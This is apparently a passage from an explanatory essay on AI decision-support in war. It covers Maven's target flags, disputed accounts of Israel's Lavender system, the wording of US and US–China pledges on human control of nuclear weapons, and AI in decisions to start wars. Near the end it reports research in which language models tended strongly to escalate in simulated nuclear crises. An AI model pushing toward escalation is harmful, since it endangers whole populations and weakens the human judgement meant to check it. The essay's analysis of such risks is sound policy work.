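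These flags are objections, so the new Maven is a large trial of asking AI to challenge a decision. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets have outdated records and that analysts working alone would catch five. If the software flags eight of the ten and analysts check the rest as carefully as before, they should catch one of the remaining two. If analysts stop checking unflagged targets, they miss both, which is still fewer than the five they would miss working alone. But if the software flags only four and analysts stop checking the others, they miss six. Central Command would need to know both how many outdated records Maven flags and whether its analysts now check unflagged targets less carefully.

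The answer now matters far beyond Central Command, because more than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Palantir has also made civilian protection part of its sales pitch, TIME reported in November (*Palantir's New Pitch*, 2026).

### Lavender

Both what Israel's Lavender system did and how people used it are disputed. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said a sample check had found about 10% of the identifications to be wrong.

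If those figures applied to everyone on the list, reviewing all 37,000 people would have taken about 206 hours, and about 3,700 of them would have been listed by mistake. Blanchard and Bruun note that another program, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly used mobile phone locations to alert operators when a target reached a particular place. Abraham's sources said this was often the family home.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that it assessed every strike individually. Both sides therefore agree that Lavender existed and brought together intelligence on suspected militants, but they disagree about whether it produced a list of people to attack and whether analysts did more than approve the list.

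Lavender would be an information system by the army's description and a recommendation system by the officers'. The label matters less than the 20 seconds spent reviewing each name. An analyst could have used either kind of system responsibly by spending an hour testing each name against other evidence, or misused either by checking only the person's sex. No one, including the Israeli government, has published the logs that would show which happened more often.

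Some of the most serious allegations concern rules that people made. Abraham's sources said that, early in the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If the sources are right, commanders set that trade-off themselves and applied it across thousands of cases. Keeping AI out of proportionality judgements would not have ensured that anyone weighed each attack separately.

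### Two promises about nuclear weapons

Nuclear powers have made their promises of human control in single sentences, so small differences in wording matter. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, which set out Biden administration policy, had gone further by committing the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

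| Possible job for AI | 2024 US–China statement | 2022 US posture |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to launch | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Recommending a launch to the president | Not restricted | Needs a person in the loop |
| Reporting an incoming attack to the president | Not restricted | Needs a person in the loop |
| Carrying out a launch order | Not clearly covered | Needs a person in the loop |
| Sorting routine intelligence | Not restricted | Not restricted unless it is critical to the decision |

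A 1983 incident shows why the word "informing" matters. A Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had no authority to launch anything, but he judged the report to be a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more missiles. The 2022 wording would keep a person in that position, whereas under the 2024 wording a government could replace the officer with software that sent the warning straight to its leader, who would still control the decision.

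A leader who received the warning directly could easily misread it. The chance that an alarm is real is

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) · P(attack) / P(alarm)

Suppose, using invented numbers, the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. An alarm then has only about a 1% chance of being real, because false alarms are much more common than attacks. If a second system with the same accuracy and entirely separate causes of error also gives an alarm, the chance rises to about 99%.

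Nearly all of the extra confidence from using both satellites and radar comes from keeping them separate. If one AI model merges their data and issues a single warning, a fault in the model can corrupt both sets of data. The ICRC warns more generally that when several decision-support systems feed into one process, an error in one can spread to the rest. Someone who saw only the merged warning would technically be in the loop but would have nothing to compare it with.

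The main weakness of the 2022 wording is that it doesn't specify what the person in the loop must see, how long they must have or which actions are "critical". It was also one administration's policy, which a later president can replace. The 2024 statement has the advantage that a rival power agreed to it. Neither government could easily have checked a promise about how the other informs its leader.

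The ICRC is stricter than either, saying that AI decision-support systems must never form part of nuclear command and control. This rule would exclude AI analysis as well as recommendations. Supporters of this rule would have to accept losing any warning that AI could provide sooner or more accurately than existing systems, including a warning that an alarm is false.

### Deciding to go to war

A government usually has more time and involves many more people when deciding whether to start a war than when responding to a missile warning. Toni Erskine and Steven Miller argue in *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024) that researchers have concentrated on weapons and neglected this earlier decision. They worry that leaders may defer to machine outputs, that opaque reasoning could make a decision to fight less legitimate, and that AI could change how the institutions involved decide.

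Suppose a neighbouring country is moving troops to the border. Software could supply data, such as the number of field hospitals the neighbour has set up. It could supply scenarios, such as how the neighbour would respond to a mobilisation. Or it could recommend attacking the neighbour's airfields before its aircraft take off.

A photograph can confirm the number of field hospitals, but the scenarios, though they count as analysis, are as hard to test as a recommendation. A flood forecaster can build a record over hundreds of forecasts, but wars between any two countries are too rare for that, and each one changes how both sides behave afterwards. If the neighbour attacks in most of the software's scenarios, a cabinet may conclude that war is inevitable, though the pattern could come from the model's training.

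Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which advanced language models tended strongly to escalate when time was short. No real population is at risk in a simulation, so the results may not carry over to a real crisis. But a government that used a model to play the enemy would be running the same kind of simulation.

AI might also make war less likely. It could show that a neighbour's feared mobilisation matches its annual exercise, or present the case for waiting when nobody in the cabinet wants to look weak. But leaders would have to want that advice. A government that had already decided to fight could keep asking for scenarios until it had a set that supported its decision.

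The same problems continue after a war begins. Feldstein told Newsweek that targeting systems don't assess whether more and faster strikes lead to victory. He thinks leaders confused speed and scale with success, and that the Iran war surprised them. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the war started. The number of targets destroyed is accurate and useful analysis, but a leader who mistakes it for progress can prolong a war, even if no software recommended going to war.
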